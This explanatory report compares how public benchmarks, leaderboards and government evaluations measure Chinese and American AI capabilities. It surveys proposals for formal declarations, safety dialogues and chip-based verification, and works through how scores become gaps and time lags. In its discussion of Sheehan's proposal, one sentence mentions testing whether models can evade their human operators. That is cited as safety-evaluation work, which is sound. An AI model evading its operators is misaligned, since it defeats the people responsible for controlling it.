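# What public AI leaderboards reveal about Chinese and American AI capabilities, and what formal declarations between states would add

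## How one country learns what another's AI can do

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each has commercial and military reasons to want to know how good the other's models are. Most of what outsiders know comes from test results. Companies, universities, private research groups and a few government offices publish these online, and no treaty requires them to.

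On 24 April 2026, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models. DeepSeek (2026), a notice for programmers, advertised the larger one, V4-Pro, as a rival to the top models that other companies keep private. The notice linked to the model's files and to a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which compares V4-Pro's scores on some twenty tests with those of three American and two other Chinese models. On 1 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office within the standards agency NIST, published its own evaluation of V4-Pro. CAISI ran the model on cloud computers and used tests it chose itself, some of them not public. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best models by three to six months in reasoning, while CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months overall. Published estimates often differ like this, for reasons discussed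 later. Anyone could read both documents for free, and no agreement between the United States and China required either country to publish them.

### Benchmarks, and models that outsiders can test

Both documents consist largely of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to different AI models to compare them. GPQA-Diamond, for example, is a set of hard science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. V4-Pro scored about 90 per cent in both DeepSeek's test and CAISI's. PortBench, which CAISI built, is closer to a programmer's daily work. The model receives a working command-line tool in one programming language and has to rewrite it in another. Some scores are ratings instead of percentages. DeepSeek used 114 problems from online contests for human programmers to calculate a rating for V4-Pro like those given to chess players.

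*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) observes that scores of this kind underpin much of the public discussion of AI progress. These scores can be too high or too low. A task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also specified precisely enough for developers to train for, so a high score may reflect preparation more than ability. A model that can do the work may still score low because of an incidental failure. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, also inflates scores. One defence is a held-out benchmark, such as PortBench, whose owner keeps the tasks private so that nobody can train a model on them. But outsiders cannot inspect the tasks either, so they have to trust the owner.

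People also use benchmarks to work out who is ahead and by how much. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date. The public frontier counts only released models, since developers may have better ones they haven't released. Distance from the frontier can be measured as a score gap or a time lag. A score gap is the difference between two models' results at one date, in points or per cent. A time lag is the number of months between one country reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it.

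How much an outsider can check depends on how the developer releases its model. Training a model means adjusting a vast set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and whoever has those numbers has the model. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, is one whose weights anyone can download. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4*, on the day of release, that the files came to 865 gigabytes and carried the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Few people own a machine that could run the model, but a government office can rent one, so CAISI needed neither help nor permission from DeepSeek. It repeated the company's GPQA-Diamond measurement to check that it had set the model up properly.

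Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, defines closed models as those whose weights the developer does not release, so others cannot freely copy them. It would give auditors secure access to information that the companies do not publish. Testers without that access depend on the developer's service, which can fail. DeepSeek, for example, left OpenAI's GPT-5.4 out of its comparison on very long texts because too many queries to the model got no answer.

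A closed model can later become open. Willison (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that DeepSeek at first offered its updated V4-Pro of August 2026 only through a service, and later added that the weights had appeared. Still, there is a rough national pattern. In DeepSeek's comparison table, the three American models are closed and the two Chinese rivals are open-weight. American officials can thus run many of China's best models on their own machines, while Chinese officials mostly cannot do the same with America's.

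### Who publishes the results

Developers usually publish the first information about what a model can do. A technical report describes how a company built a model and how well it scored on benchmarks the company chose. The company often tests its competitors' models as well as its own. A system card describes a model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of red teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. It lets a company disclose what a model can do without handing over the model. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the record of a workshop held by OpenAI and a Berkeley research group, notes that outsiders have trouble verifying the contents of system cards, and that between hostile states a developer may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report.

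A public leaderboard is a published ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes. Its advantage is that it puts rival companies' models in one list. The best-known voting site is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor enters a request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site uses these votes to rank the models. The ranking measures users' preferences, which the site's operators call subjective.

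Independent trackers develop no leading models themselves, but collect or run tests on other firms' models. Epoch AI, a research group, does both. It combines many benchmark scores into a single index and writes tests of its own, including one with questions about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. Its web page *Open-weight models* gathers its dated estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. These estimates compare kinds of release, so someone still has to convert them into a comparison between countries. Artificial Analysis, a company, puts new models through a common set of tests and publishes a combined index along with prices and speeds. LiveBench replaces its questions at intervals to limit contamination. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, graphs the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. Company leaders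 and policy analysts have cited the graph widely, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*.

Yearly reviews are slower. Stanford University's AI Index collects a year's benchmark results, among other things, in one volume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by a large group of researchers, cites the Index's 2025 edition. New models appear every few weeks, so a ranking in an annual volume goes out of date almost at once. The volumes are more useful for trends over several years.

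Government offices such as CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom also test models. The British institute has compared the cyber capabilities of open-weight and closed models, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that comparison to general readers. Such offices can use tests that no developer has seen. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not later pick the ones that made V4-Pro look bad. But CAISI is part of the US government, and readers in Beijing may be as wary of its findings as readers in Washington are of DeepSeek's.

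China has its own evaluators. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a set of testing tools with a public leaderboard, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs a similar platform, FlagEval. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, publishes a framework for managing the risks of the most capable models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites the second version of Concordia's framework, from July 2026.

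### Public sources, a state's own means, and declarations

All these publications provide informal transparency, meaning knowledge of a state's AI capabilities that comes from public sources and that no government has committed to share. CAISI's test of V4-Pro counts even though a government carried it out. The test used files that a company had posted publicly, and CAISI published the findings voluntarily, without committing to publish more.

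Governments also gather information without relying on the other side's goodwill, using means such as satellites and informants. They often keep the results secret but sometimes share them. Member states have given satellite images and documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the world's nuclear inspectorate, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment as a case where this helped. Such information is more limited for AI, because a satellite can identify a data centre but not the abilities of the models inside it.

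In a formal declaration, one government tells another about its AI capabilities, as an agreement between them requires. The United States and China have no such arrangement for AI, but governments make declarations in other fields. In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, agreed to exchange reports every year. Each should report by 15 April on the previous year, including its research centres and laboratories, according to *Confidence Building Measures*, a page of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. The state itself supplies the information, under headings and by a date that all have accepted, and other governments can compare it with what they know from other sources.

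The biological reports are a confidence-building measure, a step that aims to reduce misjudgment between rival states without limiting what they may have. A government that sees foreign troops gathering near its border cannot easily tell an exercise from the start of an attack. If the neighbour announced the exercise a month earlier, the government can judge more easily, even though the troops are just as strong. The list in UNODA's *Military confidence building measures* includes advance notice of exercises and missile tests, exchanges of data on the size and location of military units, and hotlines between heads of state.

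Writers differ over how binding a confidence-building measure must be. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats such measures as voluntary and non-binding. Shoker and colleagues include both formal and informal measures, and some that companies take instead of states. Their list for AI includes hotlines, incident sharing, system cards and evaluation sharing. Some developers already publish system cards and evaluations without any agreement between governments. A formal declaration of AI capabilities would be among the most binding measures, because one government would be obliged to provide it to the other.

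Official proposals have so far favored looser arrangements. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) lists voluntary transparency declarations among the measures states could adopt for new technologies, and common testing standards among those for military AI. The board expects measures for new technologies to remain non-binding in the near term. It also found it hard to settle what measures for military AI should cover and who they should apply to. A declaration about AI would face the same difficulty, since private companies build most of the models.

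Washington and Beijing have taken a smaller step. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, announced in September that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the American proposal was aimed at "moving from opaque to more transparency". Lonergan points out that the arrangements cannot be enforced or verified. Their published terms also do not commit either government to tell the other what its models can do. The dialogue may still produce some knowledge. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reported that former US officials argued in July that talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances.

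*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the case for wanting more than public scores. Evaluations of another country's models measure progress more directly than the amount of computing power that went into them. If two states had agreed to move slowly, such evaluations could help each trust that the other was doing so, provided that somebody could show the testers had done their work properly. CAISI was able to test V4-Pro without a declaration from Beijing, but only because DeepSeek had chosen to release the weights.

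## Three views of what the public record is worth

CAISI's test of V4-Pro can support arguments both for and against formal declarations. The test required no diplomacy, so governments may already be able to learn what they need. But DeepSeek could withhold its next model's weights, which is a reason for governments to promise each other the information. Other writers would rather have the two governments compare safety tests or track each other's computer chips than exchange figures on whose models are better.

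These people have seldom argued with one another directly. Most were writing about whether companies should release model weights, or about what the United States and China should discuss in the AI dialogue they agreed to in May 2026. Some of their arguments support more than one view.

### The public record is enough

No single author states this view in full. The case for it comes from several people, some of whom would not accept the conclusion.

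This view starts from what companies want. A developer that needs customers has to show what its model can do, and one that needs investors has to keep showing it. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, needs both, and no government has to order a firm like that to publish its scores. CAISI noted in its assessment of Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 that the company had already sold shares to the public and planned a second listing in Shanghai. Z.ai's market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion by 17 July 2026.

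Such a firm also has reason to overstate its scores, so it matters that a rival can check them. In The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper write that researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model with no need for "blind trust or specialized infrastructure" between countries. Z.ai, for example, called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI ran its own tests and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but behind the American frontier. It put the model's overall capabilities close to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. The tests gave American officials an estimate of the gap, tied to a known release date, without their having to ask Beijing for anything.

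The argument has supporters in China too. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, defended open release at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu said that it gave people better chances to find and solve problems, and that "the lack of transparency among the giants makes people nervous". The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* goes further, calling the complete opacity of some large companies' models the greater worry. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, objected that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that outsiders could spot problems in DeepSeek's assistant more easily than in ChatGPT. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August similarly warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

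Fu and the letter's signatories were discussing safety and did not ask whether governments need to exchange anything. Their argument also applies to capabilities, since people who can examine a model for faults can also measure its strengths. This access helps Washington more than Beijing because the leading American models are mostly closed.

Official diplomacy is also slow. Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI. Arms treaties took longer. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984), a draft article by its director, Kenneth Adelman, counts eight years of work for the 1963 nuclear test ban and almost seven for the second agreement limiting long-range missiles and bombers. Adelman cited these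 figures to urge Americans to be patient, but he also proposed a quicker route.

The article appeared in *Foreign Affairs* that winter, and *The New York Review of Books* read it as one of two that revealed the Reagan administration's thinking. It begins by arguing that an agreement is worth only as much as its effects. If the aim is fewer weapons and a smaller risk of war, each side can take steps alone without signing anything, tell the other what it is doing, and hope for similar steps in return. Such "parallel policies" are quicker to adopt than treaties and easier to change, and they avoid endless disputes over what to count.

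Adelman gave three examples. NATO had decided on its own to withdraw 2,400 nuclear weapons. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before a treaty banned them. Quiet discussions about keeping nuclear weapons from other countries continued as scheduled after Moscow walked out of the main arms talks in late 1983.

The point about what to count applies well to AI. Negotiators in the 1970s struggled to say when an altered missile became a new one, and Adelman thought this was no easier than deciding the same question for a car or a household appliance. DeepSeek updated V4-Pro within four months of its release and kept the name. A treaty on AI models would have to specify whether that was a new model, while anyone reading a leaderboard can look at the new scores.

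The precedent is weaker than it looks in other ways. Adelman was writing about cutting weapons, not about learning what the other side had. He presents parallel policies as a supplement to treaties and calls for talks on "sharing more and accurate information". He also complains that Soviet officials could learn a great deal from the American press and Congress, while Americans had no such sources in the Soviet Union. In AI, Beijing would be the side with grounds for that complaint, at least about commercial models. A few years later, as both blocs cut their forces without agreements, Bunn argued in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* that arms negotiators still had a job.

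### The public record is a base for a formal exchange

Loke and Casper also think the public record is not enough. They argue in The Wire China that open-weight models are the easiest place for two distrustful governments to start working together, because anyone can check them. They propose a technical working group that would meet regularly to share concerns and good practice. The group could then write common standards for high-risk open-weight models and later discuss limits for closed ones.

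Other writers also want an official channel, but they disagree about what to share through it. Few think the governments should tell each other how capable their models are.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the most detailed plan for doing so. It is by four people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers human extinction a likely result of AI that far surpasses people. The four want the United States and China to lead a halt to work on such systems, and an appendix describes six stages by which the world might reach that halt and move beyond it. In stage one, the two governments would track chips and AI research and declare a limited part of what they found.

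Stage two comes closest to a formal declaration of capabilities. Each year, the two governments would exchange confidential reports on "high-consequence" AI systems. A report would cover

- the purpose and capabilities of each system,
- the hardware that runs it,
- the location and capacity of data centres.

The declarations would leave out model weights and algorithms. The Chinese and American governments would also give each other notice before any training run or deployment above an agreed size. Other countries could choose to join by reporting how many large data centres and models they had. The stated aim is to keep either side from mistaking rapid progress in AI for preparation for an attack. Leaderboards do little to prevent that mistake, because they rank models without showing what a government intends to do with them.

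The outline presents these stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. It does not define a high-consequence system or say whether a government should describe capabilities in test scores or in words. The reports would also be yearly, and CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind the best models, so a report could be older than the lag it was supposed to describe. The advance notices would be more useful here. In the finished agreement, an international technical body would test the models itself and could give governments a summary of the results. No government would get access to another's models without the owner's consent.

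*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that China and the United States soon begin telling each other where their major AI data centres are and giving updates on "internal AI capabilities". The exchange would lay the diplomatic groundwork for later inspections and help each government judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophically dangerous. This is the strongest reason for wanting more than public scores, since studying released models cannot show how good the unreleased ones are.

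The "evaluation sharing" that Shoker and colleagues proposed in 2023 is much narrower than it sounds. AI companies would share sets of requests that a model ought to refuse, such as requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They could then compare how reliably their models refuse. Small companies that cannot afford panels of experts would gain most. The recipient would learn how well a model's safeguard works, but not how capable the model is.

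The narrowness is deliberate, because states dislike agreements that reveal too much about their capabilities. Research on making a model safer is largely separate from research on making it more capable, so rivals can cooperate on the first and keep the second to themselves. Shoker and colleagues still expected problems. American export rules restrict some weapons-related information, so many companies avoid it in their tests. Refusals cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. The workshop's participants also doubted that access to shared data would attract the United States or China, since both already have plenty of data.

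Three proposals from 2026 deal directly with the new dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, would have officials and technical experts meet often and exchange the following:

- how each side perceives a given risk and evaluates it,
- testing protocols and red-teaming methods for use before a model's release,
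- ways to reduce the risk, including methods for keeping a model under control.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that the United States and China regularly update each other on a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Their word "evaluates" could cover actual test results on particular dangers, but they emphasize methods. The two sides might also promise to call if something urgent happened. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out bargaining, a treaty and even shared norms, and they would keep chip export controls, China's commitment to open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

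Xiao, the deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, discusses some of the same issues from Beijing. Xiao hopes the two countries can converge on how to evaluate models and release them responsibly, what testing to expect before release, how to classify risks and how to report incidents. A joint technical working group would meet regularly to compare experience. Designated contact points in each government would share news of major accidents, unexpected behaviour by leading models, serious AI-enabled cyberattacks and newly found vulnerabilities. The two sides might also agree on which infrastructure deserves protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. Xiao does not ask either government to report its models' scores.

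The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* focuses more on who would conduct the talks. It expects the dialogue to take at least a year or two of work before it yields much. The result could combine technical channels between the two countries' evaluation experts, political oversight, and a few confidence-building measures, starting with ones on cyberattacks and biological misuse. The difficulty is an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test models are not the people who can make commitments. CAISI has experienced testers but no power to stop a release. CnAISDA, which might seem to be its Chinese counterpart, is a network of institutes that does no testing of its own, although some of its members do.

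The Asia Society also describes an American executive order of June 2026 that makes an exchange of scores harder. The order set up a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities, because publishing the thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations. Developers may volunteer models for testing up to 30 days before release. US officials will therefore hold results that no leaderboard shows, and they seem very unlikely to share them with Beijing. Administration officials also reportedly told CAISI in June to pause its public evaluation reports. The GLM-5.2 assessment contains figures from mid-July, so the pause either ended or had exceptions. Still, supporters of a formal exchange can fairly argue that an administration could stop publishing part of the public record at any time.

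### Capability scores are the wrong thing to exchange

Several writers object to exchanging scores, but they do not all want the same alternative. Some worry about how rankings affect relations between rivals. Others think safety practice or computing power matters more.

Xiao gives an example of the first concern. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in 2026, Silicon Valley was shocked at how close it came to American models. An argument broke out in Washington over whether Chinese firms had "distilled" American models, meaning trained their own on the outputs. The Treasury Secretary then floated sanctions, and China's commerce ministry complained of double standards. Xiao takes this as a reason for the governments to talk more rather than for anyone to publish less. But the same news might not have been received any better in an official declaration.

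Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, offers the fullest alternative, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, so each government should reduce the risks of its own AI for its own reasons, whatever the other does. The two could still share news of emerging threats and good ways to detect and contain dangerous capabilities, and compare approaches to testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its human operators. American researchers have more experience with such tests, while Chinese regulators have more experience with the everyday work of registering and testing models under detailed rules.

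A test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability, so that a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Where the details seem too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it has abandoned caution to win the race. A benchmark score cannot correct that belief, and a high one may strengthen it. Conversation can do more, even between officials who do not trust each other. An American official cannot take a Chinese official's word that Beijing takes a danger seriously, but a few hours of detailed discussion will often show whether anyone there has thought hard about it. Sheehan describes the result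 as confidence in the other side's understanding, not in its intentions.

That is a real but limited gain, because a government may understand a danger and run the risk anyway. Sheehan acknowledges this and would combine what officials learn in the talks with a sober assessment of the other side's interests. Sheehan also accepts that the approach may not be enough, and treats binding agreements as a bonus. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the "parallel" framework for their own proposal, so there is no sharp line between building on the public record and turning to a different subject.

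Shoker and colleagues suggested an even more modest exchange, which would not reveal to a rival how good a government's AI systems are. Governments could publish the minimum standards a system has to meet before they buy or use it. They could also name the officials who approve worrying systems, or just say which capabilities need extra approval.

People who want enforceable limits on AI need evidence that is harder to fake than a conversation, and they mostly look for it in hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how one state could check that another was obeying rules on large AI projects, meaning those that run thousands of specialised chips for months. The inspecting state would have to confirm that the other's statements about its declared projects were true and that it had no large undeclared ones. The paper describes six largely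 independent ways to do this: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, for example, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. A full version of any one of these could be enough, though the hardware methods still need a lot of research. The paper includes open-source information and satellite images only as less robust supplements.

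*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains the focus on chips. Few companies make them, so inspectors can track them from the factory. Data centres are easier to hide, and developers may learn to spread one training run across many small ones. Inspectors could begin counting chips on site immediately if governments let them in. Such a system might be as strict as the MIRI draft, which would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. It would also ban training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. By the draft's figures, DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about four times that number.

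These writers also have technical doubts about relying on scores. A tester has to know that the model being tested is the one the other country actually uses. Both sides also have to protect their secrets during the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers one solution, a sealed section of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, but today's chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state. The test also has to measure the right thing, and evaluation is a young science that often cannot guarantee this. Baker and colleagues add that even a genuine score below an agreed limit proves little until someone has shown that the limit keeps people safe.

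Counting chips does not remove the need for scores, however, because methods improve and the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. The MIRI paper acknowledges this, and the technical body it proposes would test models partly to learn when the training limits need to change. Baker and colleagues likewise list checking test results as one verification task, which implies that they see some value in scores.

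Baker and colleagues disagree more sharply with Sheehan about trust. Sheehan considers trust unnecessary, because each country would act on safety regardless of the other. Baker and colleagues think states may refuse to restrain themselves unless they can check on their rivals. Both could be right, since better safety testing does not put a country at a disadvantage the way a cap on its most powerful models might.

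### Four questions that divide the views

Those who would rely on the public record need its scores to be accurate, or at least need the errors to be small and known. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. If the gap is much wider on tests that developers could not have trained for, readers of public leaderboards will underestimate it.

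Public leaderboard scores leave out unreleased models, military systems and the safeguards around any model. The more they leave out, the stronger the case for asking governments to declare it. The gaps may be larger for one country than for the other, and a country that can already see most of its rival's models has less reason to reveal its own in exchange for a declaration.

**How have governments reacted?** If officials have used public scores to correct exaggerated fears, that would count in the scores' favour. If the scores have mainly led to alarm, accusations and new restrictions, official figures could make matters worse, and Sheehan's preference for talking about safety looks wiser.

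In a formal declaration, a government can disclose things about its country's AI that outsiders can't find out, including what the models are for, but it can also lie. Baker and colleagues treat a declaration as the starting point for verification, so they think its value depends on whether the other side can check it. Advocates of confidence-building measures expect some benefit even before any checking, because the other government can question specific claims on the record.

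## How test scores become a gap between two countries

In the first half of 2026, CAISI reported that Chinese AI trailed American AI by eight months, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months, and Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that publishes the AI Index, reported that the gap between the two countries had shrunk to 2.7 per cent. These figures conflict less than they seem to. All three come from combining many tests or votes into one score per model, then comparing the best scores from each side. Estimating a time lag also requires converting the difference in scores into months. There are several reasonable ways to do each step, and switching from one to another can halve or double the gap.

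### One number per model

CAISI's test of V4-Pro shows why a single benchmark is not enough to measure the gap between two models, since the size of the gap depends largely on which tests are chosen. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, on nine benchmarks. Both models solved 96 per cent of the problems in one set of contest mathematics, but on PortBench GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4-Pro 44. V4-Pro is 14 points behind on a plain average of all nine benchmarks. The difference grows to 21 points without the three mathematics benchmarks, and is 2 points on those three alone.

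CAISI avoids part of this problem by using item response theory, a method examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, so a student who gets half of a hard test right ranks above one who gets half of an easy test right.

In CAISI's version, AI models take the place of students and benchmark tasks take the place of questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

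p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. It approaches 100 per cent as ability rises above difficulty, and zero as ability falls below it.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI estimates them from a table of results, which in May 2026 covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table. CAISI openly chose to give the same weight to each of five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so three sets of contest problems count for no more than the cyber tasks.

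Only the difference between θ and δ enters the formula, so CAISI can put the zero wherever it likes and make the unit any size. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a chance of 80 per cent means odds of four to one. With this unit, the formula becomes

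p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(δ − θ)/400</sup>)

The report on V4-Pro uses practically the same scale. It equates 200 points with a tripling of the odds, and if 400 points multiply the odds by ten, 200 points multiply them by the square root of ten, which is a little over three.

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4-Pro scored 800, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times V4-Pro's. The formula gives these success rates for tasks at four illustrative levels of difficulty.

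| Difficulty of the task | GPT-5.5 succeeds | V4-Pro succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.8% | 97% | 3 points |
| 800 | 93% | 50% | 43 points |
| 1,400 | 31% | 3% | 28 points |
| 2,000 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1 point |

The two models differ in ability by the same amount in every row, but the gap in their scores depends on how hard the tasks are. It would be three percentage points on easy tasks and 43 on moderately hard ones, and it peaks at about 58 on tasks whose difficulty is halfway between the two models' ability levels. A shrinking gap in scores is therefore poor evidence that one country is catching up, because the test may have become too easy for both countries' models.

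Real benchmarks complicate the comparison further because each mixes easy and hard tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent and V4-Pro 46. Those scores imply odds of success that differ by a factor of four or five, well short of 14. Puzzles that both models almost always solve or almost always fail bring their scores closer together. The formula also simplifies by assuming that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, which cannot be quite true.

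Epoch AI drops that assumption in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. The index works with a model's total score on each benchmark, not its result on each task, and gives every benchmark a slope, α, as well as a difficulty, D. For a model of capability C,

expected score = σ(α[C − D])

When a benchmark has a steep slope, small differences in capability produce large differences in score among models near its difficulty level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two equally difficult benchmarks. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to climb from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A gap of ten percentage points on WeirdML therefore reflects a larger difference in capability than the same gap on ARC-AGI.

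The method can also place models on one scale when they have no tests in common. Few benchmarks suit both a model from 2023 and one from 2026, because the old tests are now too easy and the new ones would have been too hard in 2023. Models from the years between have scores on some old tests and some new ones, so the method can use them to connect the two. Epoch AI rates a model only if it has at least four scores that are neither near zero nor near perfect.

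Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the difference between their scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that scores are meaningful only when models are compared. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change. GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 points in Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 to 161.7 in the data of 1 September, an increase equal to about two months of progress at the recent American pace.

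### Percentages of a rating

Arena's votes involve no task with a known difficulty, but the opponent's rating can replace the difficulty, δ, in the formula. The formula then gives the chance that voters will prefer one model to the other. Chess ratings work this way, and Stanford HAI describes Arena's ratings as inspired by them.

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena with 1,503 points, while the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, had 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). If Arena's points work like chess ratings, this 39-point difference means voters would choose the American model over the Chinese one about 56 times in 100.

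The well-known gap of 2.7 per cent is a 39-point difference divided by a rating of 1,464. The percentage has no useful meaning, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent. The difference in points is more informative, because it predicts how votes would split. A lead of 300 points, for example, would win about 85 votes in 100. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points in May 2023, when the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. The 39-point gap is much smaller, so Chinese models have gained a great deal of ground with Arena's voters.

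The Next Web compared the 2.7 per cent gap with an earlier gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points "across major benchmarks". The earlier figures are differences in test scores, while the 2.7 per cent is a share of a rating. The gap did narrow, but subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show by how much.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes another widely quoted percentage for the gap. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), this gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, then fell to 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. The article cites Chinese gains in LiveBench's ranking but does not explain how the analysts calculated the percentage. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent, after the September release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

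If these are percentages of LiveBench scores, they make more sense than a percentage of an Arena rating, because zero on a test means no correct answers. But a small percentage gap can still correspond to a large difference in capability, as in the worked example, where a success rate of 97 per cent is only 3 per cent below one of 99.8 although the models are 460 points apart. LiveBench replaces its questions, which should keep scores from getting close to 100 per cent. The fall from 15 per cent to 3 probably reflects some real catching up, but it does not mean that four-fifths of the gap in capability has closed.

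### Matching dates

Expressing the gap as a time lag avoids the problem of units. To calculate the lag, an analyst uses a dated list of scores to find when the leader's best model had the score that the follower's best model has now. The following scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex (US) | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (US) | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |
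| GPT-5.5 Pro (US) | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (US) | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 |

When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it scored about five points below Claude Fable 5. It scored above the best American model of February but below that of March. China was therefore 5.3 months behind counting from the February release, or 4.4 months counting from the March one. American capability presumably passed Kimi K3's level between those two releases, but companies release models only periodically, so the scores don't show exactly when.

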